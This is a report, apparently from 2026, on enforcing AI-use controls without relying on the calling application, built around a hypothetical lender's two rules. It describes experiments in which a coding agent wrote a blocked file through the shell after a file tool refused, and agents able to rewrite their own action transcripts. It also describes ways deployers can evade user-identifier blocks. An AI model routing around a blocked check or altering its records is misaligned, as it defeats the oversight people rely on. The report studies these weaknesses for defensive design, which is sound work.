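# Enforcing controls on AI use without relying on applications to cooperate

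## What does it mean for a control to depend on the calling application?

Most people and organisations use AI models through other software, such as a bank's loan system or a programmer's coding tool. The company that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it is the provider, which may be the model's developer or a cloud company working with the developer. The software that sends requests to the model and acts on the answers is the calling application, and the organisation that builds or runs that software is the deployer.

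Laws, the provider's terms and the deployer's own policies set rules about how the model may be used. The calling application is the obvious candidate for applying those rules, since it already handles both the request and the answer. The alternative is to check them somewhere the application does not control: on the provider's servers, on the organisation's network, at the system where a decision takes effect, or in hardware. Computer security has worked on a closely related problem since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

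### One request, from form to letter

A hypothetical lender uses an outside provider's model to assess loan applications and has two rules. Rule A requires human review before the lender refuses any loan. Rule B forbids the lender from using the model to infer an applicant's ethnicity.

An applicant fills in the lender's web form. The loan system, which is the calling application, combines the form with instructions to make a recommendation. It sends this text to the model provider through a gateway, a server through which an organisation's requests to models or tools must pass. The provider checks the key that identifies the lender's account, may run the text past a classifier (a model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden), and feeds it to the main model. The answer returns by the same route and recommends refusal because the income is too low. The loan system then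 marks the loan as refused in the lender's ledger and triggers a letter.

| Stop | Who runs it | What is visible there | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The applicant, or a loan officer | The form and whatever the screen shows | Only to stop using the service |
| Calling application | The lender's loan team | The form, the request, the answer and what happens next | Any request, any effect |
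| Gateway | The lender's IT or security department | Requests and answers that pass through it | Requests and answers |
| Provider | The company serving the model | The text of the request, the account, the answer, earlier calls from that account | A request, an answer or the whole account |
| Model | The provider | The text of the request | It can decline in its answer |
| Answer on its way back | Provider, then gateway | The recommendation | Either can withhold it |
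| Effect | Whoever runs the ledger and the mailing system | The decision about to take effect, with any approval attached | The decision |

Any stop on this path where someone can check a rule, and turn away what breaks it, is an enforcement point.

A model cannot refuse a loan, although people speak as if it can, which may make the model's row look odd. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in isolation as a function from a sequence of tokens (fragments of words) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects. The surrounding software turns the model's output into actions, so a recommendation to refuse a loan remains text until the loan system acts on it.

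### Why the provider may see one breach and not the other

A breach of rule B happens in a request. Suppose an analyst at the lender adds a line to the instructions asking the model to estimate each applicant's ethnic background from surname and postcode. That line arrives on the provider's servers in plain text, where a classifier could flag it. The classifier might miss a disguised version, such as a request to sort surnames into five unlabelled groups. This report discusses later how well provider filters catch such disguised requests, but the evidence does at least pass through them.

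By contrast, no test of the provider's records can show whether an application follows rule A. Two lenders could run identical software up to the moment the answer arrives, after which one puts every recommended refusal into a queue for a loan officer and the other sends the letters immediately. Both send the same text and receive the same answer, so the provider holds identical records for them. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk AI actions, draws on an older result that a checker watching a program run can enforce only those policies that can be decided from the events observed so far. That result applies here because the event that decides rule A comes after the last one the provider observes.

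The provider could require a declaration, such as a field in each request stating that a human will review any refusal. But a lender that skips the review can still fill in the field, and when the request is made, the statement is only a promise. The provider could also ban loan assessments outright, which would prevent breaches of rule A through its own service but also block every legitimate use.

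The provider would need what Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls "putting strings on information", which means keeping some control over information after releasing it. The paper gives the example of a tax adviser who receives a client's income figures and should not be able to pass them on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. It says that computer systems with this kind of control were rare and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

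Another of their examples suggests where rule A could be enforced. An airline lets its reservation agents make and cancel bookings but doesn't authorize them to print a passenger list. When the police ask for one, the request has to go to the right level of management. The lender can similarly let its loan system propose a refusal but not record one, so that the ledger accepts a refusal only with a loan officer's approval attached.

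The ledger can't enforce rule B because it receives "refused" or "approved" but never the question that someone put to the model. In this layout, no single point outside the loan system has the information to enforce both rules. The loan system has all of it, which is a large part of the temptation to leave the rules there.

### Cooperative controls

A cooperative control works only if the calling application carries it out or reports truthfully. The opposite kind works whatever the application does, because the check happens at an enforcement point that the application cannot skip or alter.

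Software engineers have long treated it as a design flaw for a server to rely on the client, the software that contacts it, for the server's own protection. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this flaw as "client-side enforcement of server-side security". MITRE's *CWE-602* illustrates it with a server that accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change an address. The official client always logs in first, so the server doesn't check for a login before changing an address. An attacker can delete the login step from the client and change other people's addresses. The entry also cites a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control products from 10 vendors. Several of the vendors had left authentication to the client. The lender's design has the same flaw if the loan system checks for human review and the ledger accepts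 whatever the loan system sends.

Whether a control depends on the calling application is determined by who can remove or bypass it, not by where it runs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a line of work on "inline" monitors, where a tool rewrites a finished program so that checks run within the program's own code. These checks run inside the application but don't depend on its author's cooperation. A policy server on a separate machine, however, is still a cooperative control if the application decides when to consult it.

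### Four ways cooperation fails

Developers can simply forget to include a control, and this is probably a common failure. The lender's developers, for example, might build the review step into the web form but forget the overnight job that processes paper applications. MITRE warns that an implementer can mistakenly leave a check out of a single code path, and recommends managing trust in one central place to reduce the risk. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, observe that developers of AI agents (systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools) generally embed policies in application code or tie them to one framework, so enforcement varies between implementations. They work for SuperAgentX AI and propose a central policy layer as the solution, so they have some interest in describing the problem this way.

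A control can also exist but not work, such as a review screen that counts a closed window as approval. CPO Magazine, reporting on the 2025 edition of a widely used ranking of web security risks by the non-profit OWASP, says 3.73% of tested applications had at least one of 40 known weaknesses in access control, the top-ranked category. That figure combines missing checks with faulty ones and isn't specific to software that calls AI models, so it shows only that such errors are ordinary.

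An application can also misreport. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists a website plugin that awarded prizes based on a message sent from the visitor's side of the connection. By changing one number in that message, a visitor could win the most valuable prize every time. At the lender, a developer might hard-code a field to "reviewed: yes" to get a test to pass and never remove it. The ledger would then fill with thousands of false statements, even though nobody meant any harm.

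In the last case, the application is hostile because whoever runs it, or has broken into it, wants to break the rule. A control that catches careless people may do nothing against determined ones. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, complained that the designers of commercial systems had considered only a benign environment and so built controls to contain accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly wrote that features for preventing mistakes may leave a system in a state where any breach is likely to be deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim the system has any security. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for agent frameworks and a tool that scans source code for calls that bypass it, and states that the scanner makes accidental bypass harder "and no more".

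Cooperative controls are still useful. MITRE advises keeping client-side checks even after duplicating them on the server, because they give honest users quick feedback and help detect tampering. If the server receives input that a working client would have rejected, that suggests someone has tampered with the client. For a lender whose staff want to follow the rules, a review step in the loan system may provide most of the control needed on most days, but nobody outside the loan system can tell which days those are.

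### What a checker needs in order to count

Anderson's study, written for the Air Force with a panel of specialists, gave the standard description of a trustworthy check. He called it a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. He set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it.

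A control must be tamper-proof, meaning that the software it governs cannot alter it. A daily transfer limit meets this requirement if it is held on the bank's servers, but not if it is stored only in the phone app, because the phone's owner can modify the app.

The mechanism must always run. If a company blocks printing of confidential files from the word processor but leaves the print button working in the file preview, people will soon learn to print from the preview.

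And it must be small enough for someone to analyse and test it completely. An e-mail filter with four hundred rules, added by a dozen administrators over ten years, may well work, but nobody is in a position to say that it always does. Attacking a system to see whether it breaks is no substitute. Anderson pointed out that the teams hired to break into computers could reveal flaws and nothing else: if a team failed, the only safe conclusion was that the security of the system was unknown. (No known team had failed.)

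He applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. To read or write files, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checker, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several teams had also broken into the system already, so it did not meet the requirement to resist tampering.

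Commenting on the second requirement, Anderson wrote that if some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If the lender's loan system can record refusals on its own authority, then the whole system is part of the machinery that enforces rule A, including its web forms, its borrowed code libraries and its handling of whatever text the model returns. Few loan systems would be small enough to verify. This is the main drawback of a cooperative control, and it applies even when everyone involved is honest.

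Writing the rule into the model's instructions is even less effective. Li and colleagues find that such rules meet none of Anderson's criteria. The model may not follow the instruction, other text in the same input can override it, and no one can verify in advance how a neural network will behave. Telling the model never to estimate ethnicity may reduce breaches of rule B, but does not enforce the rule.

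Anderson also made clear that the concept presupposes that the system has reliably identified every user, that the machines and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works. An AI provider has to identify users separately, when it decides who may call a model at all.

### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder turned "always invoked" into a general design principle, complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. This includes access during phases people forget, such as start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers must be skeptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For example, an employee who loses access to a shared folder at noon may keep reading it until evening because her laptop still holds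 the morning's permission. Similarly, if an officer at the lender approves a refusal on Monday and the applicant sends in new payslips on Tuesday, Monday's approval should not carry over.

In experiments on coding agents, Li and colleagues found that an agent can get around a check on one tool by using another. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, the file-editing tool blocks writes outside the project folder, but the agent can also run shell commands, which can write there. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the forbidden file through the shell, four times after the file tool had blocked the attempt. Five runs is a small sample, but the gap is structural, since the shell command also worked when Li and colleagues replaced the model with a script.

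Complete mediation is a property of the whole installation, so a checker cannot provide it alone. *From Intent to Execution Grant* lists among its deployment assumptions that no path bypasses the checker. *Stop Means Stop* guarantees its listed properties if every operation with outside effects waits for the gate to release it. Critics could object that this guarantee is almost a tautology, and the paper concedes that the condition must be met through practical measures because no proof establishes it.

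One way to make it true is to restrict which credentials the target systems accept. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design for cloud infrastructure in which the systems that carry out changes accept only the credentials of a single broker, so an agent that bypasses the broker has no credentials they will accept. For rule A, this means that the ledger accepts refusals only from the review system, and the loan system has no key of its own. People can then trust rule A without reading the loan system's code, though someone should still check for an old administrator password that also gives access to the ledger.

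### When the check gives no answer

When a checker's server is down, or its reply arrives late or garbled, the system must still either let the action through, which is called failing open, or block it, which is called failing closed. Suppose the lender's review system crashes on a Friday afternoon. If the ledger fails open, the weekend's refusals go out without human review. If it fails closed, no refusals go out, and some applicants wait until Monday to learn they were refused. Failing closed looks clearly better for rule A, but it would look less so if the same fault also held up approvals for people about to lose a house purchase.

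Li and colleagues tested this behaviour in two coding agents that use a model to judge whether an action is safe. They subjected each agent's monitor to five kinds of failure: a malformed reply, an empty reply, an error message, a dropped connection, and no response for 100 seconds. The agents blocked the action in all ten cases. Retries caused a delay of one to three minutes, and such delays tempt operators to switch a control to fail open.

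A related choice is what a system does by default when nothing has crashed but no rule fits the case. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. If a mechanism grants access only on explicit permission, a mistake in it tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains. A mistake in a mechanism that allows everything except what is on a list of exclusions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

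The lender's two rules differ in this respect. Rule A fits the permission form because no refusal can go out without approval. If the check malfunctions, a backlog builds up and somebody asks why. Rule B forbids one purpose but allows an endless variety of other requests, so the natural check is a list of exclusions. If a classifier misses a disguised question, nobody complains, because the applicant does not know it was asked. A lender could force rule B into the permission form by allowing only a few fixed request templates with no free text, but the model would then be much less useful.

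### Gating, monitoring and attestation

Three kinds of mechanism can work without the application's help, or with less of it. Gating blocks an action until it passes a check at an enforcement point. Monitoring records or examines what has happened so that someone can respond. Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, about which software a machine is running. It could let an outsider confirm that the loan system is the version with the review step.

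Writers in the field do not always use these terms this way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "mediation" for observing an action and evaluating policy on it, and "enforcement" for blocking, changing or undoing the action. It argues for observing everything, including actions that no one intends to block, because later decisions can draw on the accumulated record. A check that could never refuse an action would not count as mediation in the older sense of "complete mediation".

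Saltzer and Schroeder described monitoring as a simpler substitute for prevention and called it "compromise recording". Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the next user will notice. They thought computer systems rarely used this approach because a clever intruder can undo the damage and erase the record of the intrusion. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in coding agents. Two of the three they tested could, in their most permissive mode, rewrite the transcript of their own actions. A monitor that reads a log written by the application therefore still depends on the application to cooperate.

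The remedy is a record that the application does not keep. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) recommends a central gate wherever an institution can route every effect through it. Where effects can reach the target another way, the fallback is to compare the gate's records with a complete journal under independent control. This comparison finds omissions only after the effect has happened, so it cannot replace a gate when prevention matters. For example, the lender could check the letters its mailing contractor posted each week against the approvals its loan officers signed. It would discover unreviewed refusals a few days after the applicants opened them, but only if the contractor's list of letters did not come from the loan system.

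## Can applications be relied on to apply the controls themselves?

The loan system has the information to enforce both of the lender's rules, and it can also identify which member of staff is signed in and what she is trying to do. This is the best argument for leaving controls to the application, because some controls would make no sense anywhere else.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers using its models, recommends several such controls. Wherever possible, a person should review the model's outputs before anyone uses them, especially in high-stakes domains, and should have the original material at hand for checking. At the lender, the loan officer would see the applicant's payslips next to the recommendation to refuse. Developers should also generally require users to register, limit how much text they can enter, and consider replacing free text with drop-down fields.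 A drop-down list of employment types would prevent an analyst from asking about surnames, so it would help considerably in enforcing rule B. But OpenAI couldn't impose drop-down lists on all its customers without making every conversational product unusable.

Controls on agents require even more local knowledge. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide to the models that the company rates High or Critical for hacking ability, asks developers to compare each action an agent proposes with the approved scope of the work. They should hold doubtful actions for a person to approve, and block them if nobody is available to review them. A firm that tests a hospital's defences might have permission to attack the booking system but not the ventilators. The firm and the hospital set those limits in an agreement that the model provider doesn't have.

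Whether a request is acceptable can also depend on its purpose. The lender's compliance team might want to check whether the lender refuses some ethnic groups more often than others. Without records of ethnicity, the team might estimate it from surnames and postcodes, using almost the same request that rule B exists to prevent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives organisations that use high-risk AI systems a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and that basis might cover such a check. Rule B currently forbids the estimate anyway. If the lender wanted to make an exception for bias checks, it would have to apply the exception in its own systems, because a provider could not reliably tell the two requests apart by reading them.

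### What the law asks of the lender

The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations and What Enterprises Must Do*, a guide from the vendor Secure Privacy, lists twelve, including human oversight, control of the input data, telling workers about the system and keeping logs for at least six months.

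Human oversight is the duty closest to rule A. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that Article 26(2) still sets specific competence and training requirements for deployers of high-risk systems, even though lawmakers have relaxed the general duty to make staff literate in AI. But a deployer can appoint trained people to oversee a loan system without having one of them approve every refusal. A supervisor who reads a sample of refusals every Friday is arguably overseeing the system, but every refusal sent out unread would breach rule A.

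These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the affected systems and human oversight and automatic logging among the postponed obligations. According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. Until December 2027, a European lender can omit human oversight without breaching this part of the Act, though other laws, such as data protection law, may still require some.

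The Act uses "provider" differently from this report. In the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the system can be a whole lending application built around someone else's model. A lender that buys its loan software is a deployer, while one that builds its own would probably count as both deployer and provider. Secure Privacy describes the provider's compliance burden as significantly higher.

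Legal duties give the lender a reason to apply rule A but don't ensure that it does. An inspector can later demand the logs and penalise the lender. However, the logs come from the lender's own systems, and the lender sends refusal letters without waiting for an inspection.

Legislators sometimes regulate the provider of an AI system as well as the organisation using it. The European Union regulation bans deployers from using AI to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans providers from marketing a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A similar ban on providers would be harder to design for loans. A provider can inspect an image generated on its own servers, but it cannot see a breach of rule A.

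### OpenAI's safety identifier

Contracts can work faster than laws because a provider can stop serving a customer that breaks its policies. But the customer may be an application with 50,000 users, only one of whom caused the violation. OpenAI addresses this with the safety identifier, a string of characters that the application attaches to each request to show which user sent it.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells developers to identify each user with a consistent string, made by hashing an email address or internal user ID. Hashing turns text into a scrambled string that is always the same for the same input and hard to reverse. OpenAI can therefore see that forty worrying requests came from one user without learning that user's name. For visitors who haven't signed in, the application can send an identifier for the browsing session. The application must send the identifier separately to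 OpenAI's interfaces for text, images and live conversation, because an identifier sent to one does not carry over to the others.

OpenAI introduced the accompanying checks with GPT-5. A classifier on OpenAI's servers sorts requests by risk, whether or not the application sends an identifier. Answers normally appear on the user's screen as the model produces them, but if OpenAI suspects a violation, its mildest response is a delay, in which it may hold the answer back while it runs additional checks. If the checks pass, the answer starts to appear; otherwise, the request stops and the user sees none of it.

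When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it blocks that user's identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock individual identifiers. An application therefore seems able to help a wrongly blocked customer only by giving her a new identifier, which would also let a customer who deserved the block get around it.

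OpenAI also returns an error and sends a warning email if an organisation as a whole repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds. If the high-risk requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5.

OpenAI may currently restrict or block identifiers over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and it has separate checks for hacking. These checks are unlikely to catch an analyst who asks a model to guess applicants' ethnicity, so the identifier in its present form does not help with rule B. It is still worth studying because it combines a check that the application can't avoid with information that only the application can supply.

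The block doesn't depend on the application's cooperation, but the application decides whether to send an identifier, which OpenAI describes as "recommended but not required", and what that identifier is. A careless developer might generate a new random string for each request, which would make one persistent user look like thousands of people who each asked a single question. OpenAI also asks applications to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because otherwise the blocks won't be effective. A blocked user who signs up again with a different email address gets a different hash, and nothing in the two hashes links them.

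This falls well short of the foolproof identification that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted, because the source of a request is whatever the application reports. How reliable that is depends on how the application registers its users, which OpenAI also leaves to the developer. It suggests having users log in through an existing account and, to reduce risk further, requiring a credit card or identity card.

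### Who gains from sending an identifier

OpenAI gives applications a selfish reason to cooperate. Under its cybersecurity checks, an organisation that sends no user identifiers may temporarily lose all access when its traffic looks suspicious. If it sends a unique identifier for each user, OpenAI may instead restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. For example, a tutoring company might have 50,000 students, one of whom keeps asking for help breaking into other people's computers. If the company sends no identifiers, all 50,000 could temporarily lose the tutor, rather than just that student.

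This incentive should work well on a business that has many users, most of them harmless, and an owner who wants to keep it open. It is weaker for a firm whose five employees share one internal tool, since the firm can find the culprit by asking around. It may backfire if the application's owner is the one breaking the rules, because the owner could spread the forbidden requests over a hundred invented users so that each block removes only one of them. The count for the whole organisation limits this trick, but that count doesn't depend on the identifiers.

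Applications also have little incentive to detect blocked users who return. A blocked customer who opens a second account is paying again, under a new identifier with no violations on record. The application has little reason to look closely until violations across the organisation begin to add up.

Many applications reach models through an intermediary that passes their requests to several providers. OpenRouter, one such service, lets its customers supply an identifier for each end user and includes it in a hashed identity that it sends to the provider. If a customer supplies none, all its requests share one account-level identity, so a block that one person triggers can affect the whole account. OpenRouter's customers therefore have the same incentive to supply identifiers as OpenAI's customers do. OpenRouter also lets organisations register their users' identifiers and later deactivate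 them, but deactivation does not block a user's requests.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar arrangement. Vercel forwards the application's value to OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic in whichever field that company uses, and the value stays with the request if the gateway switches to another provider. On one of its interfaces Vercel cuts off values longer than 64 characters, so two users whose identifiers differ only after that point would become one. With both services, the value originates with the application, and an intermediary can pass on a false or missing identity only as faithfully as it received it. (Resold access, where the provider may not know whose requests it is serving, belongs to the later discussion of monitoring.)

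### Two hundred applications

Suppose that 200 applications all have to apply the same control, and that each does so correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them do is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so there is an 87% chance that at least one application has failed to apply it. On average, two have.

The 0.99 is an assumption and may be too high, given the faulty stop controls in agent frameworks that a later section describes. The earlier figure of 3.73% for web applications with an access-control weakness would put each application's reliability nearer to 0.96, and the chance that all 200 are sound would then be about one in 2,000. Assuming independence, on the other hand, understates the chance that all 200 apply the control, because developers borrow the same code libraries and their applications therefore tend to be right or wrong together. But when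 a popular library has a fault, dozens of applications may lose the control on the same day.

For accidental harm, the 0.13 matters little. If the 200 applications are equally busy, about 1% of requests go through the two faulty ones, and the control still prevents roughly 99% of the accidents it would prevent if it worked everywhere. If two of 200 lenders with a rule like rule A send out refusals that nobody has reviewed, that is bad for their applicants and deserves a regulator's attention, but applicants at the other 198 are no worse off.

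The calculation changes when a user can choose the application, because someone who wants a forbidden answer needs only one application that will give it, and the 198 that would refuse her don't matter. Trying ten applications at random gives her only about a 10% chance of finding a weak one, and trying fifty gives her about 40%. But once somebody posts the name of a weak application, nobody else has to search. Blocking her in one application also doesn't block her in the others if each application hashes its own internal account numbers, because she then has a different identifier in each.

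More careful developers would help less than one might hope. For a 95% chance that all 200 applications apply the control, each would need a reliability of about 0.9997, which means a failure chance of about one in 3,900. The number of applications also grows, and with 1,000 of them at the original reliability of 0.99, the chance that all apply the control is about one in 23,000.

How much a single weak application matters depends on the harm. If the forbidden answer helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, even one failure to block it may be too many, so it makes sense for OpenAI to run its biology checks on its own servers. A weak application matters much less for Rule A, because applicants don't want to find a lender that will refuse them without review. Rule B is closer to the pathogen case. An analyst who finds that the loan system won't estimate ethnicity can paste the list of surnames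 into the office assistant or a chatbot on her phone, so the rule is only as strong as the weakest tool she can use.

### Controls against an uncooperative deployer

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined how far existing controls depend on the deployer's good behaviour. He listed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are in use. Six monitor, for example by counting the tokens in each request or recording which account sent it. Seven verify, for example by signing an agent's tool calls to reveal later tampering. Seven enforce, for example with filters, rate limits or suspension of access. Ansari rated the readiness of each on a four-point scale, using academic papers and May 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

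Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms received the top rating, "currently deployable". Two need some integration work, two need research, and one is speculative. The top rating means only that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially, so a mechanism can receive it and still be incomplete or easy to evade.

Output filtering received the top rating, which covers several different arrangements. Anthropic applies its usage policy on its own servers. Amazon sells a filtering layer that customers configure, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm while keeping some other filters fixed. OpenAI runs classifiers on its own servers and also offers a free moderation service that the developer calls before or after the main request. All of these count as one deployable mechanism, although a developer can avoid the moderation service by not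 calling it. Sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to an isolated environment, also received the top rating. Of the four companies, only OpenAI supplied such an environment as a service, while the others mostly gave customers guidance on building one.

Ansari then rated every mechanism as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable against four kinds of adversary: the model's developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who retrains the model. He considered each adversary at three levels of capability, the highest being a state's. The number of mechanisms he rated adequate falls quickly as users become more capable, and even faster as deployers do.

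| Adversary's capability | Adequate against a user (of 20) | Adequate against a deployer (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

Across all three levels, only 11 of 60 ratings against a hostile deployer are adequate. Against a state-level deployer, attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits are rated partial, and the other seventeen mechanisms are rated inadequate. Rate limits still help somewhat because a deployer that wants to operate at commercial scale may have to buy capacity from a platform that sets quotas.

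Ansari concludes that the fifteen mechanisms are ready only against a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium capability, though he rates all seven enforcement mechanisms adequate even against a hostile deployer of low capability. The more favorable rating seems right, because a small company that lies to its provider still has to send its requests to the provider's servers, where it can't switch off a rate limit or reopen a suspended account. By his account, the enforcement mechanisms stop being adequate once a deployer can run a model on its own machines and no longer needs the provider. Uncooperative lenders can therefore defeat different controls, depending on whether they misreport their human reviews or download a model to escape the provider's filters.

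The two mechanisms that remain adequate against a deployer of medium capability offer less protection than the table suggests. Ansari rated the first, attestation of the model's computation, as if providers already offered it through their model interfaces, but none of the four did. Anthropic and Google both offer the second, signing of tool calls and reasoning, which lets a provider confirm that material returned to it is unaltered. Signing would reveal an application that tampered with the model's earlier reasoning, but not a lender that received an honest recommendation and sent the refusal without review.

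One person produced nearly all of these ratings. A second rater independently assessed the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, including the signing of tool calls, the mechanism with the strongest record in Ansari's adversary analysis. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when weighted to penalise large disagreements more and 0.53 unweighted. Ansari notes that with only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13.

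The finding about deployers comes from the adversary ratings, which no second rater checked. Ansari also confirmed the companies' features by searching their documentation for keywords, including one Amazon guide of roughly 4,800 pages, rather than reading it in full. When he was unsure between two ratings, he chose the more cautious one. But when companies offered different versions of a mechanism, he generally rated the most defensive one, reasoning that a regulator could require it, though he acknowledges that an attacker can choose the weakest.

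## How do model providers decide who may call a model?

A provider has power over someone who dishonestly lends out access to a model because it keeps the model on its own servers. Shevlane (2022) named and defended this arrangement in *Structured Access*. Users reach the model through an interface that the developer controls and never hold the model itself. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

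Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and copying stop users from bypassing the use controls, for instance by retraining the model until it no longer refuses. A developer can build a use control into the model or into the procedure for getting access. For example, to keep people from using its model for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients.

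Shevlane also explains why publishing only part of a model doesn't achieve the same thing. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Users couldn't run the chatbot without that code, but those who found a substitute online had the full chatbot. Developers also can't take back what they have published, whereas they can close a user's account.

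### From account to revocation

A customer opens an account and receives a key, a secret string that its software sends with every request. The provider's server looks up the key's account and returns an error if there is none. This check doesn't need the calling application's cooperation, but it shows only that the sender has the key.

Providers also increasingly want to know who is behind an account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID to unlock its advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic makes these checks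 only in some cases, such as when a customer wants certain capabilities, so a lender that uses an ordinary model may never be asked to verify its identity.

Providers also restrict access by location. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries where it offers its API. Russia is not one of them, according to a reply in *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about whether Russian IDs are eligible. The reply added that the help pages' only answer to that question was "try it out and see". Availability can also differ between models from the same company. tbreak (2026), a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's list of supported countries included the United Arab Emirates, but that its Mythos 5.1 model was available only to a set of US organisations.

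Once a customer has access, the provider can cap how many requests the account sends in a given period. Shevlane suggests such quotas partly to stop customers from copying a model by training another on its answers. Quotas would do little to enforce the lender's rules, because an analyst who wants to guess the ethnicity of 300 applicants needs only about 300 requests, which would hardly stand out in a busy loan system.

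The last step is revoking access. OpenAI warns and cuts off whole organisations, as described earlier. Anthropic's programme for security professionals also revokes special access automatically. If a company using the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, gives that access to more people than its approval covers, all of its workspaces (subdivisions of an account) lose it until the company is back within the limit.

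### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable 5.1 is generally available. It may look for flaws in software, but Anthropic redirects riskier requests, such as writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in), to its Opus models. It also redirects requests for life sciences research and development to them. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in these fields, and only customers Anthropic has vetted may use it. Anthropic has kept this pairing for the next release, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

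Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of vetting for security work, with requirements that build on one another. The tiers also loosen the safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Main things to show | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity, and a description of the work; organisations also vouch for their login security | None by default |
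| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with the owner's permission | Organisations | Also evidence of competence, background checks and company-controlled devices | 75 |
| Specialized Access | The same for systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Also authority to test such systems, and an account of what the Red Team tier prevents | 25 |

A firm that tests other companies' defences can show its competence with a recent public credit for finding a flaw or with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted piece of client paperwork. Anthropic wants links that it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

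OpenAI's counterpart is called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that its holder is present. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

With GPT-6 Astra, ordinary customers get the standard safeguards and Red customers get fewer refusals. In the third week of November 2026, OpenAI's help page listed the looser version of Astra as available only to Red customers, but by the end of the month OpenAI also allowed it for Blue users in organisations with Red approval. Reviewers consider identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a purchase alone does not secure access. After approval, an administrator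 has to switch Daybreak on for particular users or projects, and with Astra someone then has to enable it for the request.

OpenAI vets institutions when deciding what access to give life scientists. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of OpenAI's services to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI weighs several signs of good governance, including biosafety and security controls. For access to its specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, it looks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit and for strong safety oversight. Laboratories at US universities have a separate route to GPT-Rosalind, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, this route doesn't include access through the programming interface, so they can't build the model into their own software.

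### Who makes the decision

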